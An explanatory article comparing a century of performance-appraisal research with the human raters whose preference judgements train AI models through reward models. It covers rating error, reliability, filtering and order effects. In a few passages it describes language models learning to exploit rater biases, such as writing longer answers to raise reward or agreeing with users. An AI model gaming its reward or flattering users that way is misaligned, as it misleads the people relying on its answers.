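# What Performance Appraisal Research Teaches About the Human Raters Who Train AI Models

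## How employees are appraised and how human ratings train AI models

Performance appraisal is the formal evaluation of an employee's work, usually by a supervisor. Psychologists and economists have studied it for about a century, because pay and promotion often depend on it and because the ratings contain systematic errors. Companies that develop AI models now also collect ratings on a large scale. They ask people which of two responses is better, or how good a single response is, and train the model on the results. In both cases a person (the rater) turns an impression of a piece of work into a rating. Many findings about supervisors are therefore worth checking in people who rate AI responses, although the two jobs differ in ways that affect which findings apply.

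### An ordinary appraisal

*What has Performance Management Scholarship Told Us?* describes the usual appraisal, in which a supervisor meets an employee about once a year, evaluates the work on a set list of dimensions, such as quality of work, planning and leadership, and gives it a score. For each dimension, the form typically has a line or a row of points labeled with numbers or short descriptions, and the supervisor marks the point that fits. Psychologists call this a graphic scale, and it is the oldest kind of rating scale.

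Some employers rank employees against one another instead of judging each person against a standard. According to *Pay for Performance* (1991), a National Research Council committee's review of the appraisal research, ranking is typical where several people do the same job, while most of the research concerns appraisal against a standard. The committee also warns that "the scale does not measure performance; people measure performance using scales."

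An organisation wants appraisals to give an accurate picture of each person's work, but it also wants them to help it reward good performers, find out who needs training and tell staff what counts as good work. Managers dislike giving performance feedback and employees dislike receiving it, according to *New approaches to dealing with performance management*.

### The vocabulary of rating error

Take a supervisor who scores ten call-centre agents from 1 to 5 on accuracy, courtesy and speed.

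- **Interrater reliability** is the correlation between this supervisor's scores and the scores that a second supervisor gives the same ten agents for the same work.
- **Validity** is how far a score measures what the organisation wants it to measure. If both supervisors mark down agents with a strong regional accent, they may agree closely and still misjudge accuracy.
- **Halo** is the tendency of an overall impression to colour ratings on separate criteria, as when a likeable agent gets a 5 for speed that the call log does not bear out.
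- **Leniency** is a rater's tendency to score higher than the work warrants, and severity the tendency to score lower. The same ten agents might average 4.6 with one supervisor and 3.1 with another.
- **Central tendency** is the tendency to crowd ratings around the middle of a scale, so that nine of the ten agents get a 3.

These faults are partly independent of each other. If the second supervisor scores every agent exactly one point below the first, their scores correlate perfectly, so reliability figures won't show that one of the two is too harsh or too generous. The National Research Council lists restriction in range instead of central tendency. This is a broader fault, in which the rater gives everybody much the same score, at whatever level.

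Validity also depends on the purpose. The committee recounts how US military psychologists in the Second World War chose bombardiers with a test that predicted success in training. Hit rates on bombing runs caused unease, and a follow-up study, Jenkins's "Validity for What" (1946), found no correlation between test scores and success in hitting the target.

### A century of research on ratings

Until about 1980, most researchers treated appraisals much like standardised tests. They wanted them to be reliable, valid and free of bias, and worked almost exclusively on designing scales and training raters. They counted any variation that came from the rater as error. Decades of studies had found ratings on graphic scales to be unreliable, lenient and restricted in range. Many scholars blamed the forms, which gave raters little guidance, and designed new ones. In 1963, Smith and Kendall attached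 examples of good and poor work behaviour to the points of the scale. In 1972, Blanz and Ghiselli hid the scale from raters, who saw behavioural examples in random order and said whether the employee was better than, worse than or about the same as each one. Someone else then worked out the score.

This line of work yielded diminishing returns. In 1980 Landy and Farr argued that the field should instead study how supervisors take in information about an employee, store it and draw on it when filling in the form. Ilgen and Feldman, and then DeNisi and colleagues, developed the idea over the next four years. A supervisor who has come to see an employee as dependable, for example, may answer a question about specific behaviour from that general impression, without recalling the behaviour. Researchers still aimed for accuracy, but in the supervisor's judgement rather than in the form.

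By the end of the 1980s, another group of researchers, including Murphy and Cleveland, had come to see precise measurement as an impractical aim. They argued that earlier research had underestimated how much the setting matters. The same repair by the same mechanic will be rated differently in an army, which cares about "military bearing", than at a car dealership. A supervisor may also know how good the work is but have reasons to record something else. These researchers thought the useful question was what makes raters willing to use a system as its designers intended.

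In *Performance appraisal and performance management*, DeNisi and Murphy (2017) review a hundred years of studies and sort them into eight areas: scale formats, criteria for evaluating ratings, training, reactions to appraisal, the purpose of rating, the source of ratings, demographic differences and cognitive processes. Most of these correspond to choices an AI developer makes when it commissions ratings, such as whom to hire, what to show raters and how to tell whether the ratings are good.

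### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers call the basic method reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a program receives a number called a reward for what it tries and changes to get more of it. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Nobody has written a formula for a good answer to an everyday question, so developers use people's choices among answers instead. It helps that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Nathan Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the method from control problems in 2017 to language models in 2019, when raters picked from batches of four responses. In their account,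 raters later compared two responses at a time, first for summaries and by 2022 for general chat assistants.

The work begins with a prompt, which a contractor writes or the developer takes from real use. The model produces two or more responses. Developers prefer responses from a recent version of the model they are training, because models write differently and ratings of another model's writing are less useful.

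A rater then reads the responses and sometimes scores each one from 1 to 5. More often, the rater compares the pair on a single scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An early Anthropic project used a scale with eight levels, which left no middle option for a tie. The developer usually discards how much better the response was and keeps only which one the rater preferred. These choices and scores are called preference data. The preferred response may still be wrong, because the rater may have chosen the less wrong of two wrong responses.

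From the preference data the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts which responses people will favour. It reads a prompt with a response and returns a single number, r. The standard way to connect these numbers to people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

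P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point for A gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, so adding ten points to both does not change it.

Training the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model already scores A two points above B and the rater chooses A, the penalty is 0.13 and little changes. If the rater chooses B, the penalty is 2.13, and the adjustment in favour of B is much larger. The formula has no term for the rater. When 73 people out of 100 choose A, the best fit is a one-point lead for A, whether the other 27 misread the question or wanted a different kind of answer.

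In the last stage the language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person reads most of these responses. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, since the reward model's predictions get worse on text unlike anything the raters saw. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick accordingly treat a reward model as a target for optimisation, and not as an accurate representation of human values. (Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. They depend on the raters just as much.)

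### What human raters do in 2026

People no longer supply all of the training signal. When a program can check an answer, as with a maths problem or code that comes with tests, developers use the result as the reward, called a verifiable reward. They also use AI judges, which are language models that rate or compare models' responses. Outsiders don't know how much of the signal comes from each source. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

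The journalist Joseph Cox obtained instruction guides and other internal material from an OpenAI project with hundreds of contractors. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reports that a contractor reads a real user's prompt to ChatGPT, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. According to the guide, responses should show a grasp of the user's intent, help accurately, and be clear and suitably warm in style. The contractors are also supposed to make ChatGPT less flattering and less inclined to present itself as human.

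Other OpenAI projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to a document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Some of these contractors review the others' work. The rules forbid them to use AI, and employers have fired several people who did, so AI produced an unknown part of the supposedly human data.

Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. According to its system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, the company hires workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the material used for the same model, along with synthetic data from other models, and chats from users who sent feedback or agreed to share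 them. The summary does not show how much of the preference data came from humans and how much from AI. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google has thousands of quality raters who help test and improve its search and AI results. The article does not explain how Google uses the ratings, so they may not be used to train models.

A growing part of the work is writing the criteria for judging answers, before anyone rates them. Software can be checked automatically, but no program can test whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write such tests. On one project at Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, several hundred people wrote questions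 that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a rubric, which is a detailed list of the criteria that make an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers checked the result. One of the writers later moved to a project closer to ordinary appraisal, scoring conversations between a chatbot and real users on criteria such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

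Some of the people who train AI models still pick the better of two answers, while others write rubrics that a person or an AI judge will apply many times. A mistake in a rubric affects every rating that relies on it.

### Where the two activities match and where they differ

A supervisor filling out an appraisal form and a contractor rating two chatbot responses both judge work against criteria that someone else wrote, in limited time, and often without a correct answer to check against. Both have to reduce several qualities to a few marks. Their employers have to choose whether to collect scores or rankings, and they want the results for some purpose beyond measurement.

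The differences are just as plain:

| | Performance appraisal | Rating AI responses |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | The supervisor knows the employee and goes on working with them | Usually none |
| What the rater judges | Months of work, much of it out of sight | One response or conversation, in full view |
| When | Long after much of the work | Straight after reading |
| The rater's pay | A salary, for a job in which rating is a small part | By the task or the hour, for the rating itself |
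| Usual result | Scores on several dimensions | A choice between responses, sometimes with scores or comments |
| What follows | Pay, promotion or training for one person | A change in a model that millions may use |

The table describes typical cases, but a specialist may spend an afternoon on a single rubric, and some OpenAI contractors see a summary of a user's earlier chats beside the prompt. Pay also varies widely. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Advertised rates for US residents in law, medicine and finance ran from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another. Because raters vary so much, a finding about crowd workers on small tasks may not hold for a well-paid lawyer.

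Supervisors often have to defend a low score to the employee who received it. Contractors who rate a model's outputs do not face this pressure because they have no working relationship with the model. Self-interest may still affect their ratings, since they answer to whoever pays them and checks their work.

The two activities differ most in what happens after the rating. An employee who gets a poor mark can argue, ignore it or change a few habits over the next year. Employees learn what a particular boss likes, but slowly and while attending to other things. Training adjusts a language model many times, mainly to raise its predicted rating. Lambert lists several biases in preference data that can pass into the finished model this way, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user.

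The Bradley-Terry formula shows how a small bias among raters can become a general habit of the language model. Suppose that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model will fit this by scoring the longer answer about 0.4 points higher, and the language model can then raise its reward on every prompt by writing more. In an office, the same bias would only move a few employees up or down the list. Errors that favour no particular kind of answer do less damage, because they narrow the gaps between rewards without teaching the model a new habit. A developer therefore needs to know how much of the disagreement between raters comes from such errors.

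## Why raters disagree, and what pooling their ratings can fix

Two people may score the same response differently for several reasons at once. Suppose that raters score chatbot responses from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.0, and that one response deserves 0.8 more than the average. Its rater is strict and takes about 0.5 off everything. The rater also likes short answers, and this one is short, which adds 0.4. Late in the shift, the rater skims a paragraph and misses a good point, which lowers the score by 0.2. The final score is 3.0 + 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 3.5.

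Statisticians split ratings into the same four parts: the quality of the work, the rater's general severity, the interaction between this rater and this piece of work, and random error. They estimate how much each part adds to the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. They can estimate severity only when a rater has scored several pieces of work, and they usually need repeated ratings, or ratings on several criteria, to separate a rater's particular tastes from random error. A pairwise comparison removes the effect of severity, because a strict rater is strict with both responses, but the rater's taste for short answers and tiredness can still affect the result.

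### How much of a rating comes from the rater

*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) estimated how much different sources contributed to the variance in ratings for sets of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three dimensions of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. Idiosyncratic rater effects made up 62% of the variance in the first set and 53% in the second. That was two to three times the share from the managers' performance, overall and on the separate dimensions, which made up 21% and 25%. Random error made up 11% and 18%.

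Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, define an idiosyncratic rater effect as whatever one rater's ratings have in common with each other but not with other people's. This definition doesn't distinguish a boss who is hard on everybody from one who is hard on a particular manager. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, could separate the two at a British manufacturer because some of its 244 supervisors had rated more than one of the 392 managers. General severity accounted for 17% to 22% of the variance, depending on how the researchers combined the scores, and the interaction between supervisor and manager accounted for 26% to 34%. A statistical correction for severity would therefore leave the larger part of the rater's influence in place.

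Few studies of AI outputs allow the same breakdown. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three fluent Bangla speakers score how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion in 290 sentences. Every rater scored every output, for a total of 6,960 ratings. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Differences in their severity accounted for 29% of the random variation, and differences in how they reacted to particular sentences accounted for another 23%. By a related calculation, the choice of language model accounted for 0.7% of all the variation. Emojis are unusually vague to judge, and three raters are very few, so these shares probably don't hold for ordinary chatbot answers.

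### How well supervisors agree

Interrater reliability sums up these influences in one figure. In most field studies a different pair of supervisors rates each employee, so differences in severity lower the correlation between their ratings. They would not if the same two people rated everyone. In 1996 Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt combined 40 studies and estimated the reliability of a supervisor's overall rating at .52. This became the standard estimate, and critics have cited it as proof that about half of the variance in appraisals is error.

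Two newer reviews estimate interrater reliability at .65. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, argue that older reviews included the wrong pairs of raters. Many studies had compared an employee's direct supervisor with a more senior leader, who may hardly know the employee. They instead averaged the 22 samples they found in which both raters directly supervised the work. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) covers 132 samples and uses a weighting method that stops a few very large studies from dominating the average. The estimate rose because researchers chose and weighted the studies differently, so the increase is not evidence that supervisors have become better judges.

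The average also combines figures that differ by type of job and by the purpose of the ratings. The 2024 review found .57 for managerial jobs and .68 for others, and advises against using any overall mean. Speer and colleagues found .67 when supervisors rated for research and .60 when the ratings were for the organisation's own use.

### Error or perspective

Psychologists disagree about whether the part of a rating that two raters don't share is all error. In 2000 Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones called interrater reliability "the only appropriate reliability coefficient" for correcting research results. On their view, anything that two supervisors do not share is error, whether it comes from leniency, halo, a slip or a passing mood. Murphy and DeShon saw "no clear justification" for treating all of it as error. One supervisor may see an employee meet clients, while another sees the same employee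 organise deliveries. If the employee is better at one task than the other, the supervisors' ratings can differ and both be accurate.

Whether researchers treat disagreement between supervisors as error affects published results. When a selection test correlates .30 with supervisors' ratings, researchers divide by the square root of the ratings' reliability to estimate the test's correlation with performance. A reliability of .52 gives .42, and a reliability of .65 gives .37. If part of the disagreement reflects real differences in what supervisors have seen, the larger correction overstates how well the test predicts performance.

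Some evidence favours Murphy and DeShon. If disagreement were purely private error, two peers would agree no more than a peer and a boss do. Hoffman and colleagues cite an earlier review in which the average correlation was .40 between raters of the same rank and .22 between raters of different ranks. But Scullen and colleagues had found only small effects of rank, and none among peers. Hoffman and colleagues reply that earlier models of this kind were too strict because they required people of the same rank to share identical impressions. When they let the impressions overlap in part, rank explained much more of the variance and general performance much less. That doesn't show that the shared view is accurate, because peers can share a grudge against the person they are rating.

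Jackson and colleagues estimated how much of the supervisors' systematic disagreement is real by borrowing a figure from assessment centres, where candidates perform several exercises in front of trained assessors. Between 34% and 38% of the variance in assessment-centre scores reflects differences in how candidates do from one exercise to the next. Counting the same proportion of the supervisors' systematic disagreement as real raised the reliability of overall scores, averaged over about two supervisors, from .50 to at most .69 in one sample and from .49 to .66 in the other. The researchers call this a theoretical estimate. Its weakness is that the borrowed proportion describes all the variance in assessment-centre scores, and nobody knows whether it fits the disagreement between supervisors.

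Much of the argument that raters disagree because they have different perspectives rests on supervisors having seen different parts of the job. People who rate the same chatbot response see the same text, so their disagreement can't come from having seen different work. They can still want different things from an answer or know different amounts about its subject. The nearest workplace equivalent is two raters who watch the same person at the same time in the same setting, and Jackson and colleagues cite a provisional reliability of about .80 for such designs.

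### Agreement in preference data

When people choose between two responses, researchers usually report how often two people make the same choice. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 samples and cites a range of 60% to 75% for comparison. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree half the time, so 75% agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

When people give scores, their agreement depends heavily on the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model responses, and their scores correlated at .97 on average. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, the three human raters' scores correlated at .69 to .72, slightly above the newer estimates for supervisors. Agreement among the three Bangla speakers who scored emojis was only .17 to .18. A developer therefore can't assume that one kind of rating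 is as reliable as another.

These figures don't show why raters disagree. If seven out of ten raters prefer response A, the ten may be split between two settled tastes, or all of them may be close to undecided. Asking everyone again a few days later would help tell these cases apart, because settled raters would repeat their choices and undecided ones would often switch.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people chose between pairs of responses, then chose again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then used only the "much better" pairs to test their models.

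A rater who has a settled preference but fails to follow it one time in five will repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two people with identical preferences who both fail this often would also agree on 68% of pairs, which is well within the usual range for agreement between raters. Some of the disagreement in preference data may therefore come from inconsistency rather than from different preferences, though ten people are too few to settle the matter.

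### Raters who contradict themselves

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument at length, starting from survey research. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. These people had no opinion but answered anyway. Others form a judgement on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Ghafouri and colleagues think that preference data contains both kinds of answer, and that developers should find out how common they are before deciding how to combine the data.

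They examined two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses on a scale of up to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible), so the dataset contains judgements of users' requests, not of a model's answers.

The team used software to find pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. The rate for PRISM is less clear, because the main results give 136 of 683 pairs (20%) while an appendix gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold.

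The clearest cases come from PRISM, where there were 44 instances of a rater giving different scores to the same response to the same prompt, by 35 points on average. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. They had selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these proportions don't apply to the whole dataset. Wording also mattered in PluriHarms, where 17% of paired scores for differently worded versions of the same request differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a rephrased version at 0.

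The team also compared raters with one another. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and took each theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts. They divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance of the same rater's scores on random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across random prompts, while a ratio well below 1 means that the rater gives the prompts in the theme similar scores.

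The more consistent half of the raters, by this measure, scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. A rater's ratio and average harm score correlated at −.65. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and labelling the prompt harmful or harmless by majority, with 50 as the dividing line. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

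The effect appears smaller in the appendix. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the label for 17 prompts, compared with panels drawn from everyone, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together that makes 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to add two comparisons. Removing the less consistent half would alone have changed about 11% of labels. Li and colleagues also chose their prompts to provoke disagreement. Nearly two thirds came from the middle of the harm range, where a few votes easily change the label, so an ordinary set of prompts would probably show fewer changes.

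### Does filtering remove noise or people?

It is doubtful that those 17 changes were corrections, because the ratio can penalise careful raters. Someone who scores five privacy prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, because the prompts range from harmless to dangerous, will have a high ratio even if they would give exactly the same scores next month. A rater who scores all five at 90 may well get a low ratio. Li and colleagues had generated prompts at graded levels of harm, so a good rater's scores should vary within a theme. A developer who kept only the "consistent" half would train the model on stricter judgements of harm while believing that it had only cleaned the data. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the resulting reward model.

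Other common filters have a similar fault. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task. One dataset has AI safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other has survey answers from 207 crowd workers, 40 of them spammers. Each filter scores raters' reliability from the pattern of their answers, such as how often they agree with others. The developer then removes the people with the lowest scores.

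The methods for removing spammers often removed honest people who disagreed with the majority. Removing fewer than 5% of raters worked best. Removing more moved the average label away from what the genuine raters thought. Most spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, while genuine raters varied more. Someone who clicks "No" every time on a question where most people say no will agree with the majority quite often.

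*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method that looks for systematic differences between groups of raters before it treats anyone as unreliable. In simulations, it recovered a minority's views even when the minority had a quarter as much data as the majority. But it needs enough minority raters on each item, and the developer has to know each rater's group. Knowing the groups may not help much with harm ratings. In PluriHarms, ten demographic and psychological traits together explained about 2% of the variance, or about 7% when the researchers included interactions between traits, so balancing a panel by age or politics would leave most of the disagreement in place.

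Filtering out everyone who disagrees also raises agreement among the remaining raters, whether or not the labels have improved. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) makes this point about a collection of face photographs, in which agreement rose substantially once researchers kept only the images that people had already labelled alike. The higher figure applies only to those easier images, not to the full set.

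A fairer test is whether raters give the same answer when they see an item again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session, until there are 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The test catches people who click at random without penalizing dissenters who have settled views. But it misses spammers who always give the same answer, so developers need another check for them. It also misses raters who consistently misunderstand the question, such as someone who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting".

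### What averaging can do

Averaging several raters deals well with errors that differ from one person to the next. Suppose that 52% of the variance in ratings is common to all raters and 48% is particular to each. In the average of three independent raters, the common part stays at 52 while the particular part shrinks to a third, or 16. Reliability rises to 52 / (52 + 16), or about .76. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, in which r is the reliability of one rater and k the number of raters:

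reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rater's scores have a reliability of .65, averaging three raters raises it to about .85, and averaging ten raises it to .95. With enough raters, the average is reliable even when individuals agree poorly. *PainterBench* (2026) cites a set of drawings for which two people's creativity scores correlated at only .39, while the average of eight people's scores had a reliability of .84. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored 140 speech samples from language learners. Pairs of raters correlated at about .40, but the average of all 80 had a reliability of about .98.

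This arithmetic works only if several people rate the same item. A developer with a fixed budget may prefer to buy single ratings of many more items. Random slips will then average out across items, but the raters' habits will not if the same few people do all the rating. In a conventional analysis of the emoji study, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population, none of the differences was significant, and leaving out one rater could change which model came first. They calculated that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters for the same 290 sentences, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough.

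*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result for a set of AI safety ratings. When the simulation accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. The number of different raters can therefore matter more than the number of ratings.

### Errors that all raters share

The Spearman-Brown formula treats everything raters have in common as if it were the quality of the work. Suppose the common 52% is 40 points of real quality and 12 points of a shared bias, such as a liking for long answers, and that the bias is unrelated to quality. Adding raters will reduce the other 48 points but not the 12 points of bias.

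| Raters averaged | Reliability | Correlation with real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .52 | .63 |
| 3 | .76 | .77 |
| 10 | .92 | .84 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .88 |

The average does get better, but its correlation with quality can never exceed .88, and you can't see that limit in the reliability figure. With ten raters, someone looking only at reliability would think almost nothing was wrong. The nine people whose scores correlated at .97 may have been excellent judges, or they may all have liked the same superficial features.

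Majority voting can make errors more common. If the shorter of two answers is better but each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the longer one, a majority vote among nine raters gives the wrong label 73% of the time. With 25 raters the figure is about 85%, and with 101 it is about 98%. Majority voting can also hide real differences between people, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that it under-represents some social groups.

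Some developers of reward models keep the split vote instead. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes training on the proportion of raters who chose each response, using public datasets with several ratings per pair. A 60–40 split then gives the longer answer only a small lead, whereas a label that records only the winner pushes the reward model towards a much larger one. The wrong answer still leads, however, and if it leads because it contains an impressive claim that nobody checked, adding a hundred more raters who don't check it either won't correct the mistake.

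## What raters see and remember of the work they judge

Raters let a false claim pass when they lack the time, the knowledge or the access to check it. Supervisors miss problems in their staff's work for the same reasons.

In the early 1980s, Feldman, DeNisi and other psychologists described appraisal as a process in which a supervisor observes part of the work, stores an impression of it, recalls some of it when the form is due, and combines those memories into a rating. Several things can change a repair technician's yearly score without any change in the work. The supervisor may have gone along on only three of the year's four hundred visits (too little observation) and decided in January that the technician was careful (first impression). When the rating is due in December, the supervisor may remember November's complaint better than April's praise (recency). The supervisor may also have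 rated the team's best technician just before (contrast) and see last year's score of 4 at the top of the form (anchoring).

### What supervisors see

Supervisors' ratings seem to depend heavily on the parts of a job that are easy to see. The National Research Council describes a 1983 analysis in which John Hunter combined 14 studies of supervisors' ratings, tests of job knowledge and job samples, in which employees carry out typical tasks under observation. Knowledge of the job counted for twice as much in the ratings as performance on the tasks. Guion suggested that supervisors mostly meet their staff in conversation, which reveals more about what people know than about what they do. (Guion also pointed out that a job sample shows people at their best, while supervisors may be rating an ordinary day.)

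Why someone is watching also matters. In *Effect of purpose of observation on accuracy*, 182 people watched recorded lectures, either to appraise the lecturer or to learn the content, and rated the lecturer at once or up to seven days later. Both the purpose and the delay affected accuracy. A contractor who reads a chatbot's response in order to rate it has an advantage over supervisors, who usually watch their staff while trying to get something else done.

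### Memory and contrast in the laboratory

In two experiments reported in *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance* (1985), 82 people watched three lectures by the same lecturer, the last of them average. Those who had just seen two poor lectures rated the average one higher than those who had seen two good ones did, which is a contrast effect. When another 71 people rated the last lecture from memory a day later, the effect was weak and not statistically significant, so distorted memory probably doesn't explain the contrast effect.

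Memory can shift ratings in the opposite direction. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* (1986), 183 people saw the average lecture first, followed by two good or two poor ones. Among those who rated the average lecture after a delay, people who had seen the good lectures rated it higher than people who had seen the poor ones. The researchers suggest that people recall behaviour that fits their general impression, and that later events can change that impression.

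Comparing only students who saw good lectures with students who saw poor ones can't show which group's ratings of an average lecture changed. Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, therefore included students who saw no other lectures, in a study of 123 students. Poor lectures again raised the average lecture's rating. Good lectures raised it too, although the researchers found problems with that part of the experiment. Bravo and Kravitz (1996), in *Context effects in performance appraisals*, used written scenes instead of videotapes with 207 students and also found that poor examples had more influence than good ones. The evidence is therefore stronger that poor work raises the ratings of work judged after it than that good work lowers them.

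Kravitz and Balzer had asked half of their students to rate the same lecture a week earlier, and this affected the later ratings. This experiment comes closest of the group to testing anchoring. Its result also complicates checking raters' consistency by showing them an item twice, because a rater who remembers the first score may just repeat it.

Delay does not always make ratings worse. *Systematic distortions in memory-based behavior ratings* (1986) found that delayed ratings were more accurate than immediate ones, even though they showed more halo. A general impression may keep what matters and drop irrelevant detail. That helps an employer judge a whole year's work, but not a particular project.

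### Diaries as a remedy

Some employers ask supervisors to write down good and bad incidents as they happen, so that the appraisal depends less on memory. Cisneros (1996) tested this on 72 students in a college course for a master's thesis, *The Effect of Diary-Keeping on Performance Appraisal Rating Levels*. One group recorded a positive and a negative teaching behaviour in a diary every day, a second group rated the professor every week, and a control group rated the textbook instead. At the end of the course, all three groups rated the professor. The diary keepers gave the highest ratings and the control group the lowest, and the differences were statistically significant on six of nine measures.

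Cisneros had chosen a professor with a reputation for excellent teaching, and suspects that the diaries made the ratings more accurate. But the experiment had no independent measure of how well the professor taught, so the diaries may equally have made the students more lenient. Raters also have to judge what is worth writing in a diary. Balzer (1986), in *Biases in the recording of performance-related information*, examined how an initial impression affects what raters record. A diary helps supervisors remember an employee's work, but a supervisor who formed an opinion early in the year may fill it with evidence for that opinion.

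### Short responses on a screen

A contractor who compares two short chatbot answers can reread both before choosing, so forgetting matters much less than in a yearly appraisal. The order of the answers can still affect the choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a public set of preference data, reports that raters favoured the second response over the first by a margin of 5.1%. The later response may have made a stronger impression, or the second responses may have been better because better models wrote more of them.

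A cleaner test shows raters the same pair in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) had people judge 15 pairs of responses, then the same 15 with the two responses in each pair swapped, and counted how often the order swayed the choice. Developers collecting training data can randomise the order. Raters will still favour one position, but that won't benefit either model, and the data will give the reward model no basis for linking the preference to any kind of answer.

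The tendency to judge an item against the ones before it is harder to remove, and experience doesn't seem to protect against it. UBC News' *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012) describes an experiment in which medical educators watched either good or poor performances by trainees, then graded borderline ones. The grades were 30 to 100 per cent better after the poor performances, depending on the patient case. A borderline chatbot answer may likewise score well after a run of bad ones.

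The order in which a rater sees responses can affect their scores. According to *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach, 2014), judges avoid extreme verdicts early in a series, so good work scores lower at the start than at the end, and poor work scores higher. Giving each rater the items in a different random order spreads both effects across the responses but leaves individual scores just as noisy. Order effects could explain some of the inconsistent scores in the PRISM dataset, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest random ordering as a way to estimate the size of these effects.

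Raters often lose track of what they chose, even when the texts are short. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between unfamiliar texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. A developer who asks raters to justify their choices afterwards may therefore collect reasons that had little to do with the choices.

### Long answers and code

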